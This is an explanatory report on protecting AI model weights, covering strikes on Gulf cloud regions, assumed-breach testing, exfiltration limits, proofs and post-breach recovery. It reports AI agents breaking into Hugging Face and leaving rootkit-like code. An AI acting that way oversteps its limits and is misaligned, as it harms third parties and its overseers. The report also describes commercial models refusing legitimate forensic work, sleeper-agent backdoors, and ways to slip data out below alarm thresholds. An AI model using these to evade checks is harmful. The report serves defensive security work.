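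The UAE region lost two of its three zones, and the Bahrain region lost one. Several large banks in the UAE reported disruptions, as did the transport and delivery company Careem. According to Tom's Hardware, the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research organisation, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment, and fire suppression added water damage. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* gives details from an internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained. In the worst-hit building, 14 racks of servers were out of operation and another five were affected, firefighting water got inside, and the cooling failed. If those figures are right, the direct damage to servers was small for a large data centre, and much of the disruption probably came from systems that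 all the servers shared. How to separate power, cooling and fire suppression between Red Zones at different locations is an unresolved question for SL5, according to Thiergart and colleagues.

Recovery was slow, and further attacks interrupted it.

| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two of three zones go down | One zone goes down |
| April | Amazon expects repairs to take several months | Disruption to a second zone takes the whole region offline |
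| 15 September | Amazon gives up on data held only in one zone and continues work on the other two | Amazon gives up on all data held only in the region |
| Late October | Parts of the region remain unavailable | The region remains unavailable, with the next update due in early 2027 |

At the end of April, Amazon's status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September, AWS gave notice that it could not restore any data held only in the Bahrain region or in one UAE zone, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). By then it also listed the third UAE zone, which the first strikes had not taken offline, as affected. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course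 on AI infrastructure* (2026) still described both regions as only partly recovered or unavailable.

### What the strikes show about redundancy

The zones had separate power supplies and buildings, but the same drones could reach all of them. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Having several zones protects against a fire or a failed generator, and losing two in an attack doesn't mean that the engineers designed them badly for those purposes. But zones in the same region should count as one site when the threat is war.

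Customers with copies in other regions did much better. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day, according to Centrum.cz. In Bahrain, AWS began advising customers to leave after it lost the first zone in March, and most had left before the second failed in April. The remaining zones had kept the region running long enough for them to move. Customers that stayed and had no copies elsewhere lost their data. A company that loses part of its redundancy should start moving or replacing its copies immediately, even if the service still works.

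Keys should also be spread across regions. A customer who had copied encrypted files to Europe but kept the only key in Bahrain would still have lost the files. With a 3-of-5 split, no region should hold more than two shares, so that losing one region leaves at least three. Suppose the company places two shares in one region, two in another and one in a third, and each region has an independent 10% chance of destruction. The company loses the key only if it loses at least two regions, which has a 2.8% chance of happening. With all five shares in one region, the chance of losing the key is 10%. The two-share limit also prevents a government from obtaining the key by seizing the sites in one region.

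All of this evidence concerns availability. Public accounts of the strikes describe destroyed equipment and lost data, but no theft. According to Tom's Hardware, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain facility because AWS hosts US military work there, and AWS declined to comment. Nobody is known to have entered the damaged buildings to copy data, so the strikes did not test whether encryption or tamper protection would stop a thief. We can also learn little from them about model weights, which a company might keep in only one or two places for fear of theft.

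### A second site that can run the model

A stored copy keeps the weights from disappearing, but it doesn't keep the service running. For that, the company needs accelerators at another site. Spreading the load over more sites lowers the cost of spare capacity but raises the risk of theft. With two sites, each must be able to carry the full load if the other is lost, so the company buys twice the computing capacity it needs. With five, each must be able to carry a quarter of the load, so the company buys only 25% more than it needs. But if each site has a 5% chance of compromise, the chance that readable weights leak from at least one site is 22.6% with five sites, compared with 9.75% with two.

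The company can reduce this risk by keeping the second site on standby. The site stores an encrypted copy of the main model but receives the key only when it has to take over. Until then, it runs less valuable models. The copy has to be there in advance because sending it through the outbound cap could take months. If a courier delivers a new version on encrypted disks every week, the company could lose up to a week of training in a disaster at the main site.

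Spreading a data centre over more locations has similar drawbacks. The UAE is considering this for a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to EnterpriseAM, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that officials have also hinted at underground data centres. Sites across the country would be harder to destroy in one strike, though the same drones might still reach all of them. Each site that holds readable weights would need its own guards and cleared staff. At 8.4 people for each two-person post, staffing one post at each of five sites takes 42 people, compared with 8.4 for a single site, and each is a possible insider threat. A single underground site avoids the extra staffing but leaves the company dependent on one location.

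The standby site has to be as secure as the main one. In an emergency, a company might move its model to whatever data centre has free accelerators, even if that site has no weight enclave and its administrators can read the servers' memory. An attacker who can't get into the main site could damage its power or cooling, wait for the company to move the model, and steal the weights from the weaker site.

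## How can the inner layers be tested with the outer ones removed?

An operator can test its inner layers with an assumed-breach test, which gives testers whatever an attacker would have after getting past the layers that the operator assumes have failed. In an ordinary penetration test, the testers start outside. If the firewall stops them, the operator learns nothing about the enclave behind it that holds the model weights.

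If the testers get the weights, the inner layers have a vulnerability. Failed attacks are much weaker evidence of security, and no realistic number of them could show that an enclave meets SL5. Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of flaws, but only in small components and under assumptions that still need testing.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose an AI company wants to know what would happen if somebody stole an administrator's login. The test's organisers first list the layers that the theft would defeat, which here are the network boundary and the host. The accelerator's memory protection and the outbound cap would still work.

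They then give the testers everything the thief would have, including a working administrator account, network diagrams and any passwords the account can read. A connection past the two failed layers is not enough. In the earlier example of a shared administrator account, testers who started past the network and the host but lacked that account would see the accelerator fail about 8% of the time, when the true figure is about 77%.

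The test should target dummy weights with their own key, because a successful attack on the real weights would put a readable copy where it should not be. The dummy weights need the same equipment, software and staff around them as the real ones, so a company could test a new enclave just before loading the real weights.

Only a few people should know about the test, because defenders who expect an attack watch more closely. One of them has to be on call throughout to stop the test if it endangers the service and to distinguish the testers' activity from a real intruder's. The test range also needs its own containment, because AI systems under evaluation got into outside organisations in 2026, including Hugging Face (Tech Policy Press, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*).

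The organisers record how long the testers take to reach the target, how much data they remove and whether anyone notices. In this invented example, the outbound cap is 1 Mbit/s and the dummy weights are 1 TB.

| Hours from start | What the testers do | What the defenders do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Log in as an administrator | Nothing |
| 6 | Take over a host that feeds the accelerators | Receive an alert, which nobody opens |
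| 19 | Get the key service to approve their own program, and read the weights | Nothing |
| 20 | Start sending the weights out | Nothing |
| 31 | Have sent 5 GB | Notice the traffic |
| 34 | Have sent 6.3 GB | Cut the connection |

The accelerator's protection failed, but the cap limited the loss to 0.6% of the file. The cheapest improvement is probably at hour 6, when the sensor worked but nobody read the alert. A response as quick as the later one would have cut the testers off ten hours before they could read the weights, which a pass-or-fail verdict would not have shown.

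After the test, the organisers have to remove every account and program the testers added, because a real attacker could use any that remain to get in.

### Choosing among 32 combinations

A defence with five layers, such as the building, the network boundary, the host, the accelerator and the outbound cap, has 2⁵ = 32 combinations of working and failed layers. In one of these every layer works, and in another no layer is left to test. Testing the other 30 at one a month would take two and a half years. Eight layers give 256 combinations.

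Operators can skip testing many combinations of failed layers if losing a layer never helps the defender. A design that protects the weights without the building, the network boundary and the host should also protect them when only some of those three have failed, or none, so one hard test covers seven easier combinations. Similarly, if the testers' attack succeeds with only the network boundary and the host removed, they don't need to repeat it with the building removed too.

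There are exceptions. A network failure can make the weights safer while stopping the service, because a server that loses its connection may be unable to get a key.

An attack graph helps to find which combinations of failed layers matter. Each point on the graph is something an attacker might have, such as a login or control of a host, and each arrow is a step the attacker could take, labelled with what it requires. To represent a failed layer, the analyst removes the obstacles that layer created. A program can then search for every path to the model weights. If all the paths go through the key-management service, the operator should test that service first, even if it wasn't on the list of layers.

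The graph contains only the steps somebody thought of, and it doesn't show how difficult each path is. It also doesn't show which failures are likely to happen together, so the operator should add the layers' shared dependencies and test which layers a single event would remove.

| Event | Layers that may fail together | What the testers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of an administrator account | Network boundary, host, and the outbound cap if software sets it | The account |
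| Malicious update from one supplier | Network devices and hosts that install it | Control of those devices |
| Fire | Building, with its guards and cameras | An unobserved hour with racks that hold dummy weights |
| Bribed technician | Building, and perhaps the accelerator's tamper protection | A badge, maintenance tools and a server to open |

These four tests are probably a better use of money than testing the first four of the 30 combinations in numerical order, because each reproduces a situation that a single event can cause.

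### Trying to get a terabyte out

Organisers can also skip the break-in and test only whether data can be taken out. Control SC-7(10) in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests at intervals it sets. Two sets of rules on model weights build on the catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft consists of additions and changes to it, and RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 of its controls to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. RAND thinks companies could phase in the SL3 controls within six to 12 months.

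For model weights, the test file should be as large as the real one, so that testers face the same practical problems as a thief, such as where to store the copy and how to divide it among several routes out of the network. With a small file, they might be able to use a log archive that is too small for a terabyte, or send the file out without triggering an alarm that reacts to volume.

The contents of the test data also matter, because a terabyte of zeros compresses to almost nothing and could pass through a strict cap very quickly. Random numbers stored in the format of real weights avoid this and should trigger the same filters.

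The testers can check a cap of 1 Mbit/s in one day, rather than waiting 93 days for the whole terabyte to pass through it. At most 10.8 GB should get out in that day. They should measure the amount both at the boundary and at the receiving end. If the boundary meter shows 10.8 GB but 14 GB arrives, 3.2 GB left through an exit that the meter doesn't cover.

A second test should send data out while keeping total traffic just below the alarm threshold. If ordinary traffic averages 0.2 Mbit/s and the alarm sounds at 0.4, a thief can add almost 0.2 Mbit/s without setting it off. A terabyte would then take at least 463 days, or 116 if the thief compressed it fourfold. The operator can decide whether that is long enough to protect a model that may be out of date in a year.

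Volume alarms won't detect the theft of a 32-byte key. The operator can instead plant a decoy key that opens nothing and raises an alarm when somebody tries to use it. The test then measures whether the testers take the decoy and how quickly anyone responds.

### SemiAnalysis's tests of 25 cloud providers

Anyone who rents a server starts inside the provider's outer defences. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests that SemiAnalysis ran from this position between April and July 2026. Twenty-five neoclouds, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, supplied 32 clusters (groups of servers) for extensive testing. Among other things, the testers looked for ways one customer could reach another's data.

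The researchers mostly compared installed software with the oldest version that had no publicly known flaw, and checked the settings that separate customers. They also interviewed providers and customers. In some cases they built a working attack, using a second account of their own as the target to show that they could run code in another customer's space. They reported their findings to the providers, and before publishing they either checked the fixes or received written confirmation of them.

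The most serious case combined several faults. One provider ran different customers' programs on shared servers managed by Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many machines. Its software was more than two years out of date, the rules separating customers' network traffic did not work properly, and the management program on every server was reachable from the internet. The testers saw three ways to steal other customers' credentials and run code in their space, and they built one in an afternoon. A well-known company that sold access to AI models was using the same servers. Separate checks might have rated each fault as minor.

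The provider had used a product called vCluster to give each customer a separate view of the system. The company that makes vCluster replied in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had set it up against the product's documentation and explicit recommendations. Nanos and his co-authors also describe the setup as contrary to the documentation.

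Another provider separated its customers only on the monitoring screen. In the system behind it, a single access key could read every customer's logs and measurements, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency.

At several providers, the testers used a flaw published in 2025 to break out of a container, which separates a program from others on the same operating system. They gained full control of the surrounding virtual machine and stopped there. Nobody tried to break out of the virtual machine, so the test shows only that a second layer existed, although Nanos and colleagues present it as a good example of layered security. An assumed-breach test of that layer would start with the testers already in full control of the virtual machine.

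The findings show that these faults exist at some providers, but not how common they are. SemiAnalysis says "most" in its title but did not publish how many of the 25 failed. The providers also supplied the machines and knew who would test them. That could have made the results look better than ordinary service, though one provider blamed a missing network key on the rush to deliver the cluster. The article also covers only flaws that were already public, and a state would be most likely to use flaws that are not.

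The results also don't transfer directly to a weight enclave. According to Nanos and colleagues, leading AI companies rent whole physical machines and generally let the provider's staff read data about the system but not change it. This avoids many of the problems with shared servers, but a company may still share a network with other customers. On one such network, the testers could see 532 names and connection points, some belonging to other customers.

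### What 30 failed attacks prove

Suppose 30 independent attacks on an enclave all fail. If each had a probability p of success, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰. At 95% confidence, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The attacker could therefore still succeed almost one time in ten.

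| Failed attacks, with no successes | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An operator who expects 100 attempts and wants the total risk below 10% needs the rate in the last row. At one test a week, 3,000 tests would take 58 years. AI attackers are much faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the AI Security Institute's hardest range had a median cost of $168, and at that price 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000.

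Runs of the same model are not independent. If 30 attempts are ten variations on each of three ideas, they may provide little more evidence than three trials, and after three failures the true success rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). Using different models and human teams adds more evidence than repeating runs of one model.

Testers may also lack a state's methods. Suppose a fifth of the state's attacks would use techniques the testers don't know. The 30 failures give no evidence about those attacks, which might all succeed. The upper limit on the state's success rate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 9.5%, or about 28%, and no number of failed tests could bring it below 20%. Tests by intelligence agencies, as in Nevo's plan, would narrow this gap if the agencies were willing to use their best methods.

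An operator can avoid part of the problem by giving testers the access an attacker would gain by breaching a layer. For example, the operator can't find out whether a state has an unpublished way into the host's processor, but it can give testers the contents of the processor's protected memory and see what they can do with them. The test then doesn't depend on how an attacker would get in. This works for every layer except the last, because bypassing that layer would give testers the weights.

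### What a mathematical proof covers

Suppose a program enforces an outbound limit of 4 GB a day, and engineers use formal verification to prove that no series of messages can exceed it. The program keeps a count, c, of the bytes it has sent, and sends a new message of m bytes only if c + m is at most 4 GB. The count starts at zero, and every message the program allows leaves it within the limit, so the limit holds after any number of messages.

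A proof about the real code has to use the computer's own arithmetic, which can break the argument. If the program stores the sum as a 32-bit number, the sum goes back to zero at about 4.29 GB. With 3.9 GB already sent, a 0.5 GB message produces a total of about 0.1 GB instead of 4.4 GB, so the program sends the message. Testers who tried only small messages would never notice the error, but someone trying to prove the code correct would get stuck here and have to fix the code.

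The proof can't correct a bad specification. For example, a limit per calendar day allows almost 8 GB to leave around midnight, and an attacker who controls the clock can start a new day at will.

Software proofs also usually assume that the hardware works. The DDRop attack makes memory return old data, so a verified program on an affected server could do things that its proof rules out.

The running program may also differ from the one in the proof. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave a particular reply. This could expose someone who tampers with replies on a compromised server. The developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound. But Anthropic does not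 promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so people still have to compare them by hand.

FlashProve needs too much compute for routine use, with an overhead of about 72 times per GPU. Its proof for a 1,024-token request is almost 19 MB, which would take about two and a half minutes to leave an enclave whose output is capped at 1 Mbit/s.

### Whether AI makes proofs cheap enough

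Formal verification has so far been rare because it takes so much expert work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) names the operating system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert among systems that expert teams spent years verifying. Its author, a specialist, now finds verification with AI affordable and essential to productivity, but doesn't claim that others would find the same.

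Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging service Signal in half a day for less than $500. Similar work had previously taken three specialists five months. Mistakes an AI system makes while searching for a proof do not make the result unreliable, because a much simpler program checks every step of the finished proof.

RAND's AI security centre is funding a test of this on software already in use. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel. The code handles the opening exchange of WireGuard, which encrypts connections between computers. A successful proof would show that the code follows its protocol and is free of certain memory errors that attackers often exploit. It would not cover the rest of the kernel, which has tens of millions of lines.

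That difference in size supports RAND's case for minimal, purpose-built components in secure inference data centres. Ordinary AI services are harder to verify, but researchers have started working on it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a project to build software for serving language models with machine-checked guarantees. The paper cites failures of isolation between customers sharing a GPU as one reason for the work.

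*AI Security Priorities* argues that verifying even part of a system is worthwhile because it can remove entire classes of vulnerability there. Practitioners quoted by Inc. Russia are more cautious. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults in the verified code through its own tests. The heads of Proofcraft, a verification company, warn that developers who let AI write the specifications may get a false sense of security.

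Once a proof has verified the program that enforces an outbound cap, testers have little reason to send it thousands of malformed messages. They can instead try to change its clock, install a different version or find a cable that bypasses it.

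## What can still be trusted after a breach, and how is it restored?

An engineer who suspects a break-in might ask a server to list its running programs. The server's operating system produces that list, so an intruder who controls the operating system can remove their own program from it. A virus scanner on the same machine has the same weakness, because it reads everything through the operating system.

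The engineer can move the disk to another computer and read it there. But an intruder may have changed the disk's own firmware, and the second computer has to be clean too. Ken Thompson described an extreme case of this problem in his 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler, which turns source code into runnable software, could add a hidden way in whenever it compiled the login program. It could also add the code for doing this whenever it compiled a new version of itself, so the source code of both programs would show no sign of tampering.

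An operator can't rely on a compromised system to inspect itself. The operator needs a starting point that the intruder couldn't reach, and can then rebuild from it one component at a time.

### The order of rebuilding

Recovery can start from a kit small enough to fit in a safe. The kit might contain two laptops that have never joined the company's network, installation disks, the manufacturers' public keys, a signed list of approved software and printed phone numbers. The recovery team also needs a separate way to communicate, because an intruder with administrator access can read emails about the recovery.

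The operator can rely on what is in the safe only if it is older than the intrusion. If the operator keeps 12 monthly sets of installation disks and the intruder arrived 14 months ago, every set made from the company's own systems is suspect. This is a realistic problem because RAND found that advanced intruders often stay hidden for years.

| Order | What the operator restores | What happens if it skips this step |
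|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware and firmware | New software starts on a machine the intruder still controls |
| 2 | Attestation | A forged report makes an unclean machine look clean |
| 3 | Administrator accounts and code-signing keys | The intruder can approve malicious software |
| 4 | Software, then each server's own keys | The intruder reads the new keys |
| 5 | Weights and data | The service runs an altered model |

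Reinstalling the operating system does not clean the firmware. In 2018 the security company ESET reported on LoJax, malicious code that hid in a computer's motherboard firmware and survived even a disk replacement. An AI server has many more places where such code could hide, including its accelerators, network cards and baseboard management controller.

A device can recover safely if a protected component restores its firmware from a trusted copy, as NIST's guidelines on firmware resilience (SP 800-193) recommend. Without this, a management controller under the intruder's control could report a successful update without installing it, so a technician has to write to the firmware chip directly or replace the board. At half an hour per server, 10,000 servers would take 20 technicians about 31 working days, so the operator should start with the weight enclave. If the intruder may have been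 in the building, technicians also have to look for added devices.

### When attestation becomes useful again

Attestation cannot show which machines are clean while the key service still accepts a stolen attestation key or an old firmware version that the attacker knows how to break.

The operator can restore attestation in these steps:

1. The key service stops releasing keys to every machine.
2. The operator removes from its own list every device whose attestation key may have leaked.
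3. It reports those keys to the manufacturer, which can revoke their certificates for everyone.
4. Engineers update the firmware, and the key service raises the oldest version it accepts.
5. Each device enrols again, and receives the key to the weights only after a fresh report passes.

A firmware update can also replace the attestation key. AMD's processors derive the key from a secret inside the chip and the firmware version, so a new version produces a new key. If the attacker has extracted the secret, they can calculate the new key too, and the operator has to discard the chip.

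Updates don't stop the physical attacks on memory, so an attacker who extracted a key with an interposer could return and extract the new one. The operator has to keep that person away from the machine.

Revocation also takes time to reach an air-gapped enclave, which can't download the manufacturer's latest list. If staff carry the list in once a week, the key service may accept a revoked key for up to seven days. The service should refuse all requests when its list is too old. Otherwise, an attacker could keep a stolen key working by blocking the delivery.

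### New keys on unclean machines

The operator should revoke stolen keys immediately to cut off any outsider using them, but issue new keys only to clean machines. An intruder who is still on a server can read its new key as easily as the old one, and the operator will wrongly believe that the theft is over.

Suppose an intruder has infected ten servers, and an inspection finds each infection 90% of the time. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the other 65% of cases, at least one infected server passes inspection and receives a new key. If the servers share that key, the operator has to replace it everywhere again. Even an inspection that finds each infection 99% of the time misses at least one of the ten about 10% of the time. Rebuilding every server avoids this problem, as long as the rebuilding process has not been compromised.

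Engineers need new administrator accounts and code-signing keys to approve the servers' software, so they have to create these first. They can do this on the laptops from the safe. An intruder who held the old signing key could have left validly signed malicious programs in a weight enclave, so engineers have to review the source code, compile it again on clean machines and sign it with the new key.

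Changing a password may leave existing logins open. The operator has to end those sessions too, or the intruder can keep using them without the new password.

### How Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face faced many of these decisions in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used language models to sort security alerts, and noticed the intrusion when several signals fitted together. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem, explains in an article for the training organisation SANS that each early probe was too minor to escalate on its own. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

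Hugging Face removed the intruder from the affected clusters, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It contained the breach before OpenAI contacted the company, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

Staff rebuilt far more than the machines with proven infections. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the agents had left code from a hacking benchmark across the infrastructure, and that the code closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Staff rebuilt any system they were unsure about, around a third of the infrastructure. In many cases, dismantling a whole cluster was the safest way to contain the attack.

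This was probably a sensible policy even if most of the code was harmless. If rebuilding a server costs $500 and leaving an intruder on it would cost $1 million, rebuilding is worthwhile whenever the chance of an infection exceeds 0.05%. Examining suspicious files is unlikely to make a company 99.95% sure that a server is clean. Rebuilding requires clean images, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits immutable infrastructure, meaning servers that staff replace instead of modifying, as part of the successful response.

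The Alliance also credits the mass replacement of credentials. Hugging Face replaced those it knew the intruder had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that when OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation, Hugging Face had already revoked them.

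Working out what had happened was harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with leading models from commercial providers, but the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Its disclosure doesn't name the models, but Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* identifies them as leading US ones. Hugging Face eventually recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from 9 to 13 July, in a reconstruction quoted by Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

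Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The company says this let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Straight Arrow reports that the model also helped contain the attack, but Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis.

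The company advises others to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. An AI company could use its own model, unless the intruder may have altered it. A borrowed model could have hidden flaws too, so investigators should run it without network access and check its main conclusions against the logs.

Investigators could also seek approved access to commercial models. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable cybersecurity models through restricted programmes. Hugging Face later joined OpenAI's programme. Approved access should reduce refusals, but investigators would still have to send evidence to an outside company, which they can't do from an air-gapped network.

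The incident became part of a wider dispute over open-weight models. Nvidia cited it as proof that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open access may help attackers more than defenders in some cases. Hugging Face's experience supports having a model that investigators control, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

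Its statement that it found no evidence of tampering with public models also has limits. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that, in general, a lack of unauthorised software releases doesn't prove that the intruder couldn't have made one. Accounts also differ on how many datasets were stolen. Help Net Security mentions three partial datasets, while Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* gives five.

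### Checking the weights against a signed record

A company can check its weights much more thoroughly than its logs. To do this, it needs a cryptographic hash of the weights file, the same kind of fingerprint that attestation uses for code. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

Suppose the company divides a 1 TB model into 1,000 pieces before any attack, calculates a hash for each piece, and stores the signed 32-kilobyte list of hashes offline. After a breach, a clean machine calculates the hashes again and compares them with the signed list. Reading the file at 5 GB per second takes a little over three minutes. If only piece 417 has changed, the company can restore that piece from a backup.

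The signature prevents an intruder who alters the weights from replacing the list to match. The signing key has to stay offline as well. The record should state which version is current, because a model that the company withdrew for safety reasons would still have a valid signature. Once the stored file passes, the company has to load it again, since the copy already in an accelerator's memory may differ.

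Weights that are still in training are harder to check because they change constantly. Suppose an intruder got in on day 40 of a training run and the company noticed on day 60. The company can go back to the checkpoint from day 39 and repeat 21 days of training, which costs about $10 million with 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each.

The company could try to save that money by repeating a few days of training and comparing the results with the later checkpoints, allowing for small rounding differences. If the intruder interfered on only one of 20 days, repeating five days chosen at random has a 25% chance of finding the interference. The logs may narrow the search, but the intruder may have altered those too.

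A matching hash shows only that the weights have not changed since the company signed them. If an attacker planted a backdoor during training, such as harmful behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, the company will have signed the backdoored weights, and later hash checks will still pass.

Testing the model's behaviour may not reveal the backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers will find. Some backdoors can still be detected. Anthropic researchers later detected the sleeper agents from the models' internal activity,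 though only in models they had deliberately given backdoors.

Training data can introduce a backdoor, so the company has to check any data that arrived during the breach. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data kept in an isolated staging area until it passes automated screening and human review. They concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. If a model has already trained on suspect data, the safest remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and train again without that data. This requires a record of which data went into each checkpoint.

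### Shutting down or running a reduced service

Rebuilding can take days or weeks, and the operator has to decide what to run in the meantime. Two controls in NIST's *SP 800-53, Rev. 5* require the operator to make much of that decision in advance.

Under SC-24, reproduced in *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, the organisation lists the failures it expects, chooses the state each component should fall into, and decides what information to preserve. When the key service fails, it should refuse every request and keep its log.

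Under *CP-12 Safe Mode*, the organisation specifies when the system should keep working with restrictions and what those restrictions are. Staff can switch to the safe mode by hand, or software can do it automatically. Open Security Architecture, which reproduces the control, mentions air traffic control and nuclear power plants as systems that might need such a mode.

Suppose an intruder has taken over the management network of an inference cluster, a group of servers that runs finished models for customers, and may be able to change firmware and restart servers. Rebuilding will take five days, and a full shutdown costs $1 million a day. Theft of the main model would cost $500 million, while theft of an older, smaller model would cost $20 million. The operator can unplug the management network, but hidden changes may remain, so the operator estimates a 2% chance of theft from running servers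 over the five days.

| Choice | Lost revenue | Expected loss from theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the main model running with restrictions | $2 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Run only the smaller model | $3 million | $0.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Shut everything down | $5 million | None | $5 million |

Running the smaller model has the lowest expected loss here, and this holds for any chance of theft between about 0.2% and 10%. The operator should keep the main model running if the chance is lower and shut down if it is higher. The figures are invented, but the wide range is useful because nobody can estimate the chance of theft precisely during an attack.

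To enter this safe mode, staff physically disconnect the management network and set the key service to reject requests for the main model's key. They then remove the main model from the accelerators and load the smaller one. If a server doesn't respond correctly, they cut its power at the rack, because the intruder may have disabled the normal shutdown command.

An intruder on a host could still harm customers by reading their questions or altering the answers. The operator should therefore warn customers and exclude confidential work and automated decisions until it has rebuilt the servers. If it can't protect customers well enough, it has to shut the service down, even though the smaller model comes out ahead in the table.

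Preserving information after a breach can also expose model weights. Tenable's *SC 24*, which reproduces an older edition of the control, explains that saved information about a system's state makes it easier to restart. Investigators may also want a copy of a server's memory. On an inference server, that copy could contain the weights in readable form, so it has to stay inside the enclave.

The operator also needs rules for leaving the safe mode, since managers will want to end it early to stop the daily losses. The rules could require two people to confirm that each server has clean firmware and a fresh attestation before it receives the main model's key. Rebuilt servers can then return to full service one at a time, on a new management network.

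### What an operator can do after the weights are stolen

No recovery procedure can bring stolen weights back, but their value to the thief depends on what was taken. An encrypted copy is useless as long as the old key stays secret. If the thief has only part of the file, cutting the connection still helps, though someone with most of a model might be able to retrain the missing part.

A company that knows who has the copy can ask for its deletion or go to court. These steps are more likely to work against a business than against a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and tried to help once it had found the stolen credentials, but most thieves would not do this. Even a cooperative holder can't easily prove that no other copy exists.

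The company can make the stolen model harder to use at scale. It could give cloud providers ways to recognise the model, such as unusual questions that it answers in a distinctive way, and ask them to stop hosting it. But a thief needs only eight accelerators with 192 GB of memory each to hold a 1 TB model with room to spare. Restricting access to chips could keep the thief from serving millions of users, but probably not from running a few copies in private.

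A theft also makes the company's own service less safe, because the thief can search the stolen copy without limits for prompts that get past its safeguards, then use them on the company's version. Replacing passwords and keys won't prevent this, but the company can put separate filters around the model, retrain it or withdraw it. It should also tell people whose private data may have been in the training set, because models sometimes memorise passages that a thief could extract.

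If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the company can use its own copy to try to find them before the thief does and warn the affected suppliers. It should also tell the government what the model can do, including with its safeguards removed. The thief can start using the model the same day, but suppliers may need weeks to fix the flaws, so the company should draw up its list of people to call before any theft happens.
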